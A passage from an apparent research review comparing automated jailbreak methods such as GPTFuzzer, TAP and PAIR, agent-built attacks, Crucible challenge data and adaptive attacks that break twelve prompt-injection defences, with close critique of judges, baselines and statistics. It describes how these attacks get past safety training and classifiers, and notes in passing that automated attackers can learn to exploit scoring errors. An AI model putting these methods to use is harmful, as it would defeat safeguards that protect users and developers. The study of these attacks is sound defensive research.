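| Claudini, with GPT-5.5 | 33 published algorithms | Lowest loss of 6.03 with GCG alone, instead of 1.06 |
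| AgenticRed | Two existing attack systems | No improvement after the second generation without the stronger one |
| RedDarwin, with Kimi K3 | 47 published attacks and the programs evolved from them | 50% success with only the original 47 and 25% with none, instead of 75% |

The RedDarwin figures come from 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so each request accounts for five percentage points. The Claudini result is the most striking, because the agents could still search the internet. Claude found and used another published algorithm online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of GCG. Both agents benefited much more from a ready-made library with comparable results for every method than from internet search.

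Panfilov and colleagues traced how the successful algorithms developed and found that the agents mostly merged parts of published methods and then tried many settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as changing some tokens at random and continuing from there. Claude and Kimi K2.6, the two best agents, independently arrived at the same basic idea.

The researchers regard this as a lower limit on what agents can do, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a person would try smaller experiments along the way. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that a more flexible system would produce more original algorithms.

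Yuan and colleagues say that AgenticRed's best program used new strategies instead of merely recombining parts of the archive, but they trace those strategies to published research that GPT-5 had learned about in training. The program was itself a genetic algorithm, with crossover and mutation of prompts. Over ten generations against Llama 2, every new program used genetic operators and attack templates, and the researchers acknowledge that this repetition may prevent the discovery of new kinds of attack.

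AutoRISE seems to have added techniques only when its initial ones failed. Against the easier targets, 90% of its successful prompts used three of its nine initial techniques. On GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where those techniques almost never worked, the agent introduced two others, which produced 97% of the successes. Neither was new to the field, since Anil and colleagues, and Huang, Li and Tang, had published closely related techniques in 2024.

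RedDarwin directly compares combined and newly written programs. During development, the three best of each kind averaged about 97% success. On new requests and a wider set of models, the combinations averaged 85% and the new programs 72%. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the new programs succeeded on 12% to 32% of requests, while a revised version of TAP succeeded on 80%. With only three programs of each kind, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agent's new programs depended more on the models used in development than the combinations did.

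Ma and colleagues also broke the 65 evolved programs down into 364 separate mechanisms. The most common mechanisms were not consistently found in the strongest programs. How a program combined its mechanisms mattered more, and some attacks that were mediocre alone contributed useful parts to better ones. A model trained to resist every published attack may therefore still need to be defended against combinations of them.

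These experiments don't show what an agent would do with no knowledge of earlier attacks, because the underlying models were probably trained on text describing many of them. The systems also measure novelty narrowly. AutoRISE compares its prompts with those from its previous three rounds, and AgenticRed, when it searches for diversity, compares its prompts with its own earlier successes. A program could score well on either measure by using, one after another, techniques that researchers had published years before.

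## Independent tests of GPTFuzzer and TAP

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yu and colleagues report success rates of up to 96% for GPTFuzzer, while Mehrotra and colleagues report 4% for TAP. The two groups set up and scored their tests so differently that the figures can't be compared directly.

TAP starts a new search for each request and succeeds if any prompt in that search works. If *G* is the set of requests, *M* the target, and *J* a judge that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, its success rate is

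$$\text{ASR}_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i \le 340}\ J\bigl(g,\ M(P_{g,i})\bigr)$$

where *P<sub>g,i</sub>* is the *i*-th prompt that the program writes for request *g*. GPTFuzzer's top-5 rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{top-5}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{k \le 5}\ J\bigl(g,\ M(T_k(g))\bigr)$$

where *T<sub>k</sub>(g)* is the same request inserted into the *k*-th best template. Each request gets only five attempts, but the program picked those five templates after spending 50,000 queries on the same 100 questions.

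The two studies also used different requests and definitions of success. Yu and colleagues used 100 questions and counted compliant replies as successes even if they included a warning. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and counted only replies with the top rating of 10. The stricter definition probably made little difference on Llama 2, because people who labelled TAP's replies by hand also found a 4% success rate.

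The query budget can't explain the whole gap either. When GPTFuzzer worked on one question at a time, it solved 43 of the 46 hardest questions with at most 500 queries each, not far above TAP's maximum of 340. Its human-written starting templates gave it an advantage over TAP, but even with templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it solved 21 of the 46. That is far above 4%, so the long role-play format of the templates may help too, or Yu and colleagues may have used easier questions and a more lenient judge.

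### One set of templates or a new search each time

An attacker with many requests can spread the cost of a template over all of them. GPTFuzzer's 50,000 queries would pay for about 2,200 TAP searches at 22.5 queries each, TAP's average on GPT-4 Turbo. Using the templates costs something too, up to five queries per request, so for *N* requests the two methods break even when

$$50{,}000 + 5N = 22.5N, \qquad N \approx 2{,}860.$$

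With fewer requests than that, TAP sends fewer queries. With more, the templates are cheaper.

This calculation only illustrates the trade-off, since it combines a budget from Llama 2 with an average from GPT-4 Turbo. On Llama 2, TAP averaged 66.4 queries and succeeded on two of 50 requests, so 50,000 queries would allow about 750 searches and 30 successes. Yu and colleagues also chose 50,000 as a limit, and a more efficient fuzzer needs far fewer queries. TurboFuzzLLM used 4,000 on GPT-4o, which would lower the break-even point to about 230 requests.

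TAP uses compute to run its attacker and evaluator models as well as to query the target. GPTFuzzer's templates, however, can stop working when a developer updates the target, and the attacker then has to repeat part of the search.

### Shared benchmarks and their judges

In 2024, several groups tried to make such results comparable by using the same requests and judge for every attack. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, compared 18 attack methods, including GCG, PAIR, TAP and human-written jailbreaks, on 33 models. A trained classifier judged whether each attack succeeded. JailbreakBench, whose team includes all six PAIR authors, has a smaller set of requests and a public store of successful prompts that others can rerun. Neither benchmark measures what an attack costs.

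A shared judge makes results consistent, but it can still be wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues addressed this with StrongREJECT, also published in 2024. They found that the judges then in use gave high marks to replies with little useful content, which made jailbreaks look more effective than people judged them to be. They also found that prompts that get a model past its safety training often make it less capable, which lowers the quality of its replies. AgenticRed fits this pattern, with success rates near 100% but modest StrongREJECT scores.

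When other researchers reuse StrongREJECT's scoring rules, judge models can label too many replies as jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues gave the rules to three judge models and compared the majority verdict with human labels on 1,100 replies from three public collections. On average, only 66.5% of the replies the judges flagged were real jailbreaks, and the figure was 46.2% for the JailbreakBench replies. The judges were treating replies that merely discussed the topic as compliant.

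Gautam and colleagues then wrote new rules based on whether a reply would materially help someone do harm. The share of flagged replies that were real jailbreaks rose to 91.3%, while the share of real jailbreaks that the judges flagged fell only from 90.6% to 86.0%. The comparison may favour the new rules, since the group adopted them after seeing the old ones fail on these collections. Comparing StrongREJECT with yes-or-no labels also loses the detail in its graded scores.

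Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared their nine automated judges with the human labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of jailbreaks a judge catches and the share of other replies it clears. Random guessing would score 0.5. HarmBench's classifier and GPT-5.2 both scored about 0.92, TAP's original judge 0.80, Llama Guard 0.73, and AutoDAN's list of refusal phrases 0.64. People labeled 45.8% of the replies as jailbreaks, compared with 73.3% for Llama Guard and 23.3% for the judge from another attack, FlipAttack.

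Judging errors also add up over a search. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed replies, and the search stops at the first reply it accepts. If the errors are independent, an attack that never works will still record a success after *n* attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^{n}.$$

With *f* at 2%, this is about 10% after five attempts, 40% after 25 and 87% after 100. The true figures should be lower because real errors are not independent, and a judge that correctly rejects one refusal will usually reject similar ones. But a lenient judge clearly helps a long search more than it helps five fixed templates.

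### GPTFuzzer on Llama 3.1

GPTFuzzer did well in a small controlled test on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers compared it with Papillon, a fuzzer that starts without human templates, and AttnGCG, a variant of GCG that also pushes the model to pay more attention to the suffix. They gave each method 500 iterations on each of 18 HarmBench requests, three from each of six categories, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

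| Method | Requests jailbroken | Queries to the target | Running time | Paid model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 9,000 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 |
| Papillon | 4 of 18 | 6,600 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | Not counted | 6 h 26 min | None, but up to 42 GB of GPU memory |

GPTFuzzer cost about three cents per jailbroken request and Papillon about 68 cents. GPTFuzzer tries each template on all 18 requests, so it needed 500 templates for the whole experiment. Papillon writes prompts for one request at a time and needed 9,033 calls to the mutating model.

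In the original Papillon paper, Papillon consistently beat GPTFuzzer. Martignago and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to GPTFuzzer's human-written templates, which probably still work on Llama 3.1 with little change. Papillon's helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also sometimes refused to rephrase harmful requests, and the newer GPT-4o mini refused much more often. An attack that relies on a commercial model to write its prompts may therefore get weaker as that model gets safer, even if the target stays the same.

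The researchers warn that one more success or failure could change the ranking, which is too cautious for first place, where the gap is 11 requests. A bigger problem is that they applied the judge, Llama Guard, differently to GPTFuzzer and Papillon. For GPTFuzzer, they ran it on the replies that GPTFuzzer had marked as successes until it confirmed one. For Papillon, they ran it only on the best reply for each request. GPTFuzzer thus had more chances to benefit from a false positive, and nobody checked Llama Guard's verdicts by hand.

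### Both methods on twenty models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of GPTFuzzer and TAP in *OpenRT*, which lists TAP as "TreeAttack". They built a common framework for 37 attacks and tested 20 models, mostly from 2025. Every attack used HarmBench requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 as the helper model and GPT-4o mini as the judge, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as a success. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded for eight of the models, and the average over all 20.

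| Target | GPTFuzzer | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 23.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 49.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 80.5% | 93.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.0% | 58.0% | 93.5% |
| Average of all 20 | 61.0% | 57.0% | 75.5% |

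GPTFuzzer and TAP have almost the same average success rate, but their rates are distributed differently across models. GPTFuzzer succeeded on more than 85% of requests to nine models and on less than 20% of requests to five others, including the two OpenAI models and Claude. TAP ranged from 8% to 81%. A plausible reason is that a developer can train a model to refuse GPTFuzzer's recognisable style of template, after which nearly every variant fails, while TAP's prompts have no common style for a model to learn.

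GPTFuzzer's published results vary less than TAP's only because the studies behind them did not include models like GPT-5.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison table in *REPRO*, which Alotaibi and Ahmed compiled from the original studies, gives a range of 75–88% for GPTFuzzer and 4–92% for TAP.

PAIR's lead is also surprising because Mehrotra and colleagues found TAP ahead of PAIR on all nine models they tested, while Wang and colleagues found PAIR ahead on 17 of 20. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B to write the prompts, and it often wrote off-topic ones. Branching and pruning may matter less when a much stronger model writes the prompts. This explanation is only a guess, since the two groups may also have given the methods different budgets.

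Wang and colleagues also measured how many model calls and tokens the attacks on GPT-5.2 used. GPTFuzzer used the most, with 9,705 calls and 9.4 million tokens. TAP used between 1.6 and 3.3 million tokens and reached the same 11%. When its starting templates no longer work, GPTFuzzer uses most of its budget on variants that also fail.

### Rebuilding TAP from the paper

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Jailbreak Foundry* whether published attack results could be reproduced. They had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from the papers, and from the original code when it was available, then ran each attack under the conditions described in its paper. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with the 94% originally reported, a difference of four requests out of 50. PAIR succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-4, compared with a reported 62%. The 30 attacks did not include GPTFuzzer.

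Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals on average, and the typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points. The procedure slightly favoured the rebuilt attacks, because a second agent tried to improve any that fell more than ten points short of the published figure, but nobody revised those that came out too high. This second pass raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points. Without it, the rebuilt attacks would have averaged about 1.5 points below the published figures.

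Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks built with the original code to versions built from the papers alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, and for one complicated attack the gap was almost 49 points. The details missing from the papers were mostly small, such as default settings, retry rules and the exact format required for the reply. A researcher who rebuilds a rival's attack from its paper can therefore end up with a much weaker version without noticing.

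Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. TAP's success rate on GPT-5.1 was zero, although another attack in the set succeeded on 94% of requests to that model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target, as TAP does, averaged 71.5% success, compared with 45.0% for attacks that draw many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the first kind averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when a model's refusals reveal little about how close the attack came.

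### TAP as somebody else's baseline

Most recent figures for TAP and GPTFuzzer come from papers that introduce a new attack and use these two as baselines. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested TAP on four models that Wang and colleagues also tested, and the two groups' results differ widely.

| Target | TAP in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's test | TAP in Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 79.0% |
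| Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.3% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.2% | 80.5% |

Wang and colleagues used the reasoning versions of the first two models, and the two groups used different requests and judges. The judges can explain only part of the gap, because Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's evaluator was stricter than people by a factor of only about 1.4, while the rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by a factor of 19. The attacker model is a likelier cause. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran TAP with the settings from its original paper, without adjusting them for newer targets. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker, which writes far better than Vicuna-13B, the 2023 model in the original settings.

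Researchers who propose a new attack have an incentive not to tune older ones, because a weak baseline makes the new method look better and they get no credit for improving a competitor. Even honest researchers can do this. They have spent months tuning their own attack, and using the published settings for the others seems fair, but those settings were chosen for models that have since been retired.

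Ma and colleagues measured how much this can matter by testing RedDarwin's published attacks before and after the coding agent revised them. These are the results for TAP and GPTFuzzer on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target | TAP, unchanged | TAP, revised | GPTFuzzer, unchanged | GPTFuzzer, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 8% | 92% | 2% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 96% | 0% | 36% |
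| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 86% | 6% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 92% | 0% | 6% |
| Average | 32.5% | 91.5% | 2.0% | 35.5% |

The agent developed the revisions on these same requests and models, which inflates the revised figures. On 50 new requests and seven models, three of them unfamiliar, the revised TAP still averaged 81.7%. The agent could also change how an attack worked, so part of the gain came from new ideas and not just better settings. It spent only about seven hours per program on average. If a paper reports beating TAP by 40 points on a current model, a day's work might have improved the version it tested by more than 40 points.

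GPTFuzzer gained much less on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 0% to 6%. Its faster successor, TurboFuzzLLM, failed on every request to all four models before revision and on every request to GPT-5.6 Luna after it. On this evidence, mutating role-play templates has lost more of its effectiveness over time than TAP's search has.

Broad comparisons can contain failed baselines too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 1% of requests or fewer on 11 of the 20 models, including Llama 4 Scout and ERNIE 4.5, where GPTFuzzer succeeded on about 98%. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo reached 21.5% on GPT-5.2, one of the hardest targets. A working attack rarely does better on strong models than on weak ones, so they probably ran it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues are also not neutral, because several of them developed EvoSynth, the attack that came first, with 100% on 18 of the 20 models.

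Tuning the older attacks first, as Panfilov and colleagues did for Claudini, reduces this problem. Researchers could also ask the old attack's developers to check the configuration, or first reproduce one of its published results, as Fang and colleagues did. If TAP can't roughly match its published success rate on a model from its original paper, its rate on a new model is weak evidence of how well it works.

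### What a success rate has to state

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh conclude that published success rates are directly comparable only when the evaluation procedure is the same. The two formulas at the start of this section show what a report needs to specify. For *M*, it needs the exact version of the target, the date of the test, and any system prompt or filter. For *G*, it needs the list of requests and whether the search had already seen them. For the maximum in each formula, it needs the limit on attempts per request and the number of queries used beforehand to find templates. Without that last number, GPTFuzzer's five attempts per request understate the queries it used.

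For *J*, the report should include the judge model's instructions and threshold as well as its name, because the same model can give different results when either changes. The report should also compare the judge with human labels on a sample of its own replies. Ma and colleagues did this on 100 replies. Their judge labelled 47 successful, while two people labelled 42 and 45 successful.

In REPRO, the judge that guided the search also determined the final success rate, so some of the successes may count only by that judge's standards. Rescoring them with a second judge that played no part in the search can show how many.

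TAP's two results on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that a baseline's attacker model matters as much as its target. Reports of baseline results should name the attacker model and say how much effort went into adapting the older attack.

Finally, an attack success rate needs a margin of error. With a true rate of 50%, the standard error from chance alone is about seven percentage points for 50 requests and about 12 for 18 requests. Results also vary between runs. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran their own attack three times on the same 30 requests to GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 43.3%, 43.3% and 53.3% of them. Many differences that papers present as improvements are no larger than this variation.

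## Crucible: automated and manual attackers on 30 challenges

The GPTFuzzer and TAP studies did not include human attackers who could respond to the target. Crucible, a free public website that the security company Dreadnode runs, has recorded people and scripts attacking the same models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made there over 400 days ending in March 2025. Users who ran scripts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who typed their messages.

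### The challenges and their users

Crucible's challenges are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a user has to obtain a hidden string, the flag, and submit it. In many of the 30 challenges, the target's system prompt contains the flag and an instruction to keep it secret, much like the dummy password in earlier examples. In others, the user has to make the model write a particular phrase, or get a model connected to a database or a command line to reveal protected data. Most of the targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

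The website checks each flag automatically, which avoids the errors of judge models. Every user also read the same task description. This matters because instructions alone can change the outcome of red-teaming, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They gave one attacker model 45 versions of its instructions, and it succeeded more often when these included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly.

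Crucible's users varied widely in skill and commitment. In *Welcome to Crucible*, Dreadnode describes the site as suitable for people of any experience level. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one user made 37,698, or 18% of all attempts. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Only 1.97% of attempts captured a flag, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The solve rate was 95% on the easiest challenges. The hardest challenge drew more than a quarter of all attempts, but only 14 of 311 users solved it.

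### How the researchers identified automation

Users could type into a chat page or send messages from a program, and Crucible provided sample code for this. Mulla and colleagues inferred from users' behaviour which method they had used. They first grouped the messages into sessions. A session is a series of messages from one user to one challenge, with no gap longer than five minutes. They then labelled the sessions in three stages:

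1. Fixed rules labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in any minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. These rules covered 7,603 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 by hand.
2. A classifier trained on these labels looked for less obvious cases. It relied most on the number of messages, then on the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
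3. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, examined the sessions that the classifier had rated as likely to be automated.

The researchers counted a session as automated if either model classified it that way. GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, so the total should be at least that high, but the final count was 868 out of 19,823. The researchers must have dropped some sessions or made an error. They acknowledge that the method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

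The success rates are percentages of user-challenge pairs. A pair counts as automated if any of its sessions was automated. The abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who employed automation, but it is the share of pairs, 347 out of 6,627. The table includes counts calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Approach | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
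| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

Automated pairs had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but some of these results come from very few users. Mulla and colleagues count only one automated solve on one challenge and two on another.

The researchers also report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions contain about 63,000 attempts, or 72 each. That is about nine times the manual average, rather than the 59 times implied by the reported figures.

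### Which approach was faster

Manual solvers took a median of 1.5 minutes to solve a challenge, and automated solvers took 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual approach as 5.2 times faster, although the two medians give a ratio of about 7.7. They don't explain their figure, which may come from averaging over challenges. They also report that successful users spent a median of 22 minutes on a challenge, which is longer than both of the other medians and so must measure something else.

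Solve times run from the user's first message to the captured flag, including breaks. They exclude time spent writing a script before the first message, as well as all users who failed. As the researchers point out, people who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes have no reason to write a script, so the quickest solutions are nearly all manual. The medians therefore don't show that attacking by hand is faster on a given challenge.

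Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is faster on challenges that need systematic exploration, while people do better on those that need creative reasoning. But on *whatistheflag4*, which they class as systematic, manual solvers took 3.9 minutes and automated solvers 25.8, although automation had the higher success rate, 71% against 47%. Their example of automation being faster is *popcorn*, a database challenge, for which they report 82 minutes for automated solvers and 167 for manual ones. However, their results table lists no manual solutions to *popcorn*.

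The choice of average can also reverse the result. In the same table, the average time on *whatistheflag4* is 321 hours for manual solvers and 0.6 hours for automated ones. A few people who came back weeks later could explain the high manual average.

In *AIRTBench* (2025), Dawson, Mulla and colleagues had 12 language models attack 70 Crucible challenges as agents that could write and run code. They report that the agents solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times faster than people. On an easier challenge, *bear4*, people took 41.6 hours on average, while the agents that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. The agents were probably faster on many challenges, but the human average can't show by how much because it includes nights, weekends and weeks away from the site. The median for manual solvers across Crucible was 1.5 minutes, which is close to the agents' times.

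The agents also had to keep trying until they found the flag or reached 100 steps, while people could give up at any time. Even so, no agent solved the hardest challenge in the earlier study, which five of 90 people solved in the data Dawson and colleagues used.

### Whether automation caused the higher success rate

The choice of challenges does not explain the gap. If the manual pairs had been spread across the 30 challenges in the same proportions as the automated ones, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate.

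The skill of the users could explain much more of it. Users chose for themselves whether to write scripts, and those who did may have been better at attacking models anyway. The winner of a contest at the hacking convention DEF CON describes a similar choice in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Contestants could use Crucible's web page, the easiest route, or an automated testing tool, which was "a huge boost to anyone who braved learning how to use it". Contestants willing to learn such a tool during the contest are unlikely to be typical.

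Mulla and colleagues also say that 3–5% of users used automation. If this figure does refer to users, between 50 and 84 people produced all 347 automated pairs, roughly four to seven each. A few dozen skilled people could then account for the higher success rate on nearly every challenge. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the same users' results with and without scripts, but they don't report such a comparison.

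The labels also select persistent users into the automated group, because they depend on what users did after they started. A user who sends five messages and leaves always counts as a manual failure. Studies that compare treated and untreated patients in existing records have a similar problem. Patients have to live long enough to receive a drug, so grouping them afterwards can make the drug look better than it is. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* therefore recommends grouping patients by their current treatment and never by later information. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* explains that a randomised trial avoids the problem because every outcome counts towards the patient's assigned group.

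On Crucible this bias works in both directions, since people who solve a challenge in their first few messages also count as manual. The published figures suggest that early departures can't account for the whole gap. Excluding them would raise the manual success rate to 69.5% only if they made up about 60% of the 3,288 manual failures. But users spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they didn't solve, so at least half of the failures lasted that long. This check is rough, because some of those users may have sent two messages with a long break between them.

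More attempts raise the chance of a real success as well as the chance of a judging error. Manual sessions on Crucible last about eight attempts, and automated sessions about 72. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. If attempts were independent, that attack would succeed at least once in 8% of manual sessions and 52% of automated ones. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who has failed 50 times probably has a worse chance than someone just starting.

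A typical automated message probably contributed less to solving challenges than a manual one. Dividing attempts by solved pairs gives roughly 50 attempts per solved challenge for manual sessions and 260 for automated ones. One user who made 37,698 attempts could account for much of the automated figure.

Persistence is partly an advantage of automation, not only a source of bias, because one of the main purposes of a script is to make hundreds of attempts easy. A patient person can also type 72 messages, but the study can't show whether that person would have done as well. Researchers could test this by comparing users who had sent the same number of unsuccessful messages to the same challenge, some of whom then switched to a script while others continued by hand.

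Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but pairs that used both did worse than pairs that used automation alone. The mixed pairs probably include more of the difficult cases, because users often turn to a script after failing by hand. The figures therefore neither support the recommendation nor show that it is wrong.

Nasr and colleagues give further reasons why such comparisons are difficult. Open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and people put different amounts of effort into different tasks. An attempt also takes a person much more time than it takes a program. The 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed typically gave people a time limit, from 30 minutes to two weeks, and programs a query budget. Crucible's users decided when to stop. Giving both sides identical targets, as Nasr and colleagues did,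 removes only some of these differences.

The Crucible data do support the narrower conclusion that people who used scripts solved more challenges than people who didn't, across most kinds of challenge. The data also show that a low success rate per message gives a defender little protection. Fewer than one message in 50 worked, but users who kept trying, mostly by hand, solved nearly half of the challenges they attempted.

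### Any script counts as automation

Three Dreadnode researchers, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, later cited Crucible's 69.5% and 47.6% success rates as a reason to build an agent that chooses and runs attacks from a plain description of the goal (*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026). The agent has about 45 attacks, including TAP and GPTFuzzer. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Crucible study, and Dreadnode offers the agent on its platform.

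"Automation" in the Crucible study means any script, so a simple loop that resent a message with small changes would have counted. Mulla and colleagues mention brute force, pattern matching and evolutionary methods, but don't report that anyone used GPTFuzzer or TAP. The goals also differed, since Crucible's attackers tried to capture a hidden string, while GPTFuzzer and TAP try to get a model to answer harmful requests.

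The benefits of persistence may not carry over to TAP either. Mulla and colleagues' main example of automation is a session on *popcorn* that failed 613 times before a small misspelling got past the model's restrictions, but TAP tends to succeed early if it succeeds at all. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came in the first round, and by the third round there were few new ones.

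## People and machines against the same targets: the 2025 defence study and GPT-Red

Crucible's users chose their own tools and stopped when they liked, so its records can't show how a good search program compares with good human attackers. Two later studies gave people and programs the same tasks, with opposite results. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported that people solved all 29 tasks in their comparison, while a genetic search solved 69%. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

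### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues mainly wanted to test defences. Developers often test a new defence with a static attack, a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and revises its prompts until one gets through. The group attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they used the methods that seemed most promising out of four: a gradient search like GCG, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search, and a contest for human attackers. The table shows one automated result for each defence.

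| Defence | What it does | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Genetic search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | Genetic search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised system prompt against harmful requests | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Trained attacker | 100% |
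| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Trained attacker | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | Genetic search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | Genetic search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Genetic search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Genetic search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | Genetic search | 90% |
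| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden test on incoming data | Trained attacker | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Genetic search | 95% |

The attackers reached success rates of 90% or more on ten of the 12 defences. The figure for Data Sentinel is instead the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's, and it was about as high as with no defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

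These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. An injected instruction can't change a plan that is already fixed. Such systems can handle fewer tasks, but the study gives no reason to think they are as easy to break as the 12 defences tested.

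Some of the defences that resisted attacks a little also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

### The genetic search

The genetic search attacked agents in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which a model reads emails, files and messages while acting for a user. The attacker controls one piece of the text that the agent reads.

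In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote eight new ones. The program kept the best attempts in a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, but sorted them by length and diversity instead of risk category and attack style. Each search could send up to 800 queries. The researchers also tried a simpler genetic algorithm and concluded that the choice of algorithm probably makes little difference.

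The next table covers the two prompting defences that the search attacked. Each cell gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, followed by that of the search, over 80 scenarios.

| Target | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
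| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that these two defences add no robustness. This holds for the first three models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would easily produce in 80 scenarios. They think a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they did not test this.

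Successful searches were usually short, with a median of 13 to 17 queries on Gemini and Llama, 37 on MetaSecAlign, and 38 to 74 on GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

### What fixed lists and short searches miss

The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with static tests most clearly. The fixed attack never worked on it, with no defence or with any of the seven external defences the researchers added. A developer who relied on this attack would have given the undefended model and all seven defences a perfect score. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios on the same systems.

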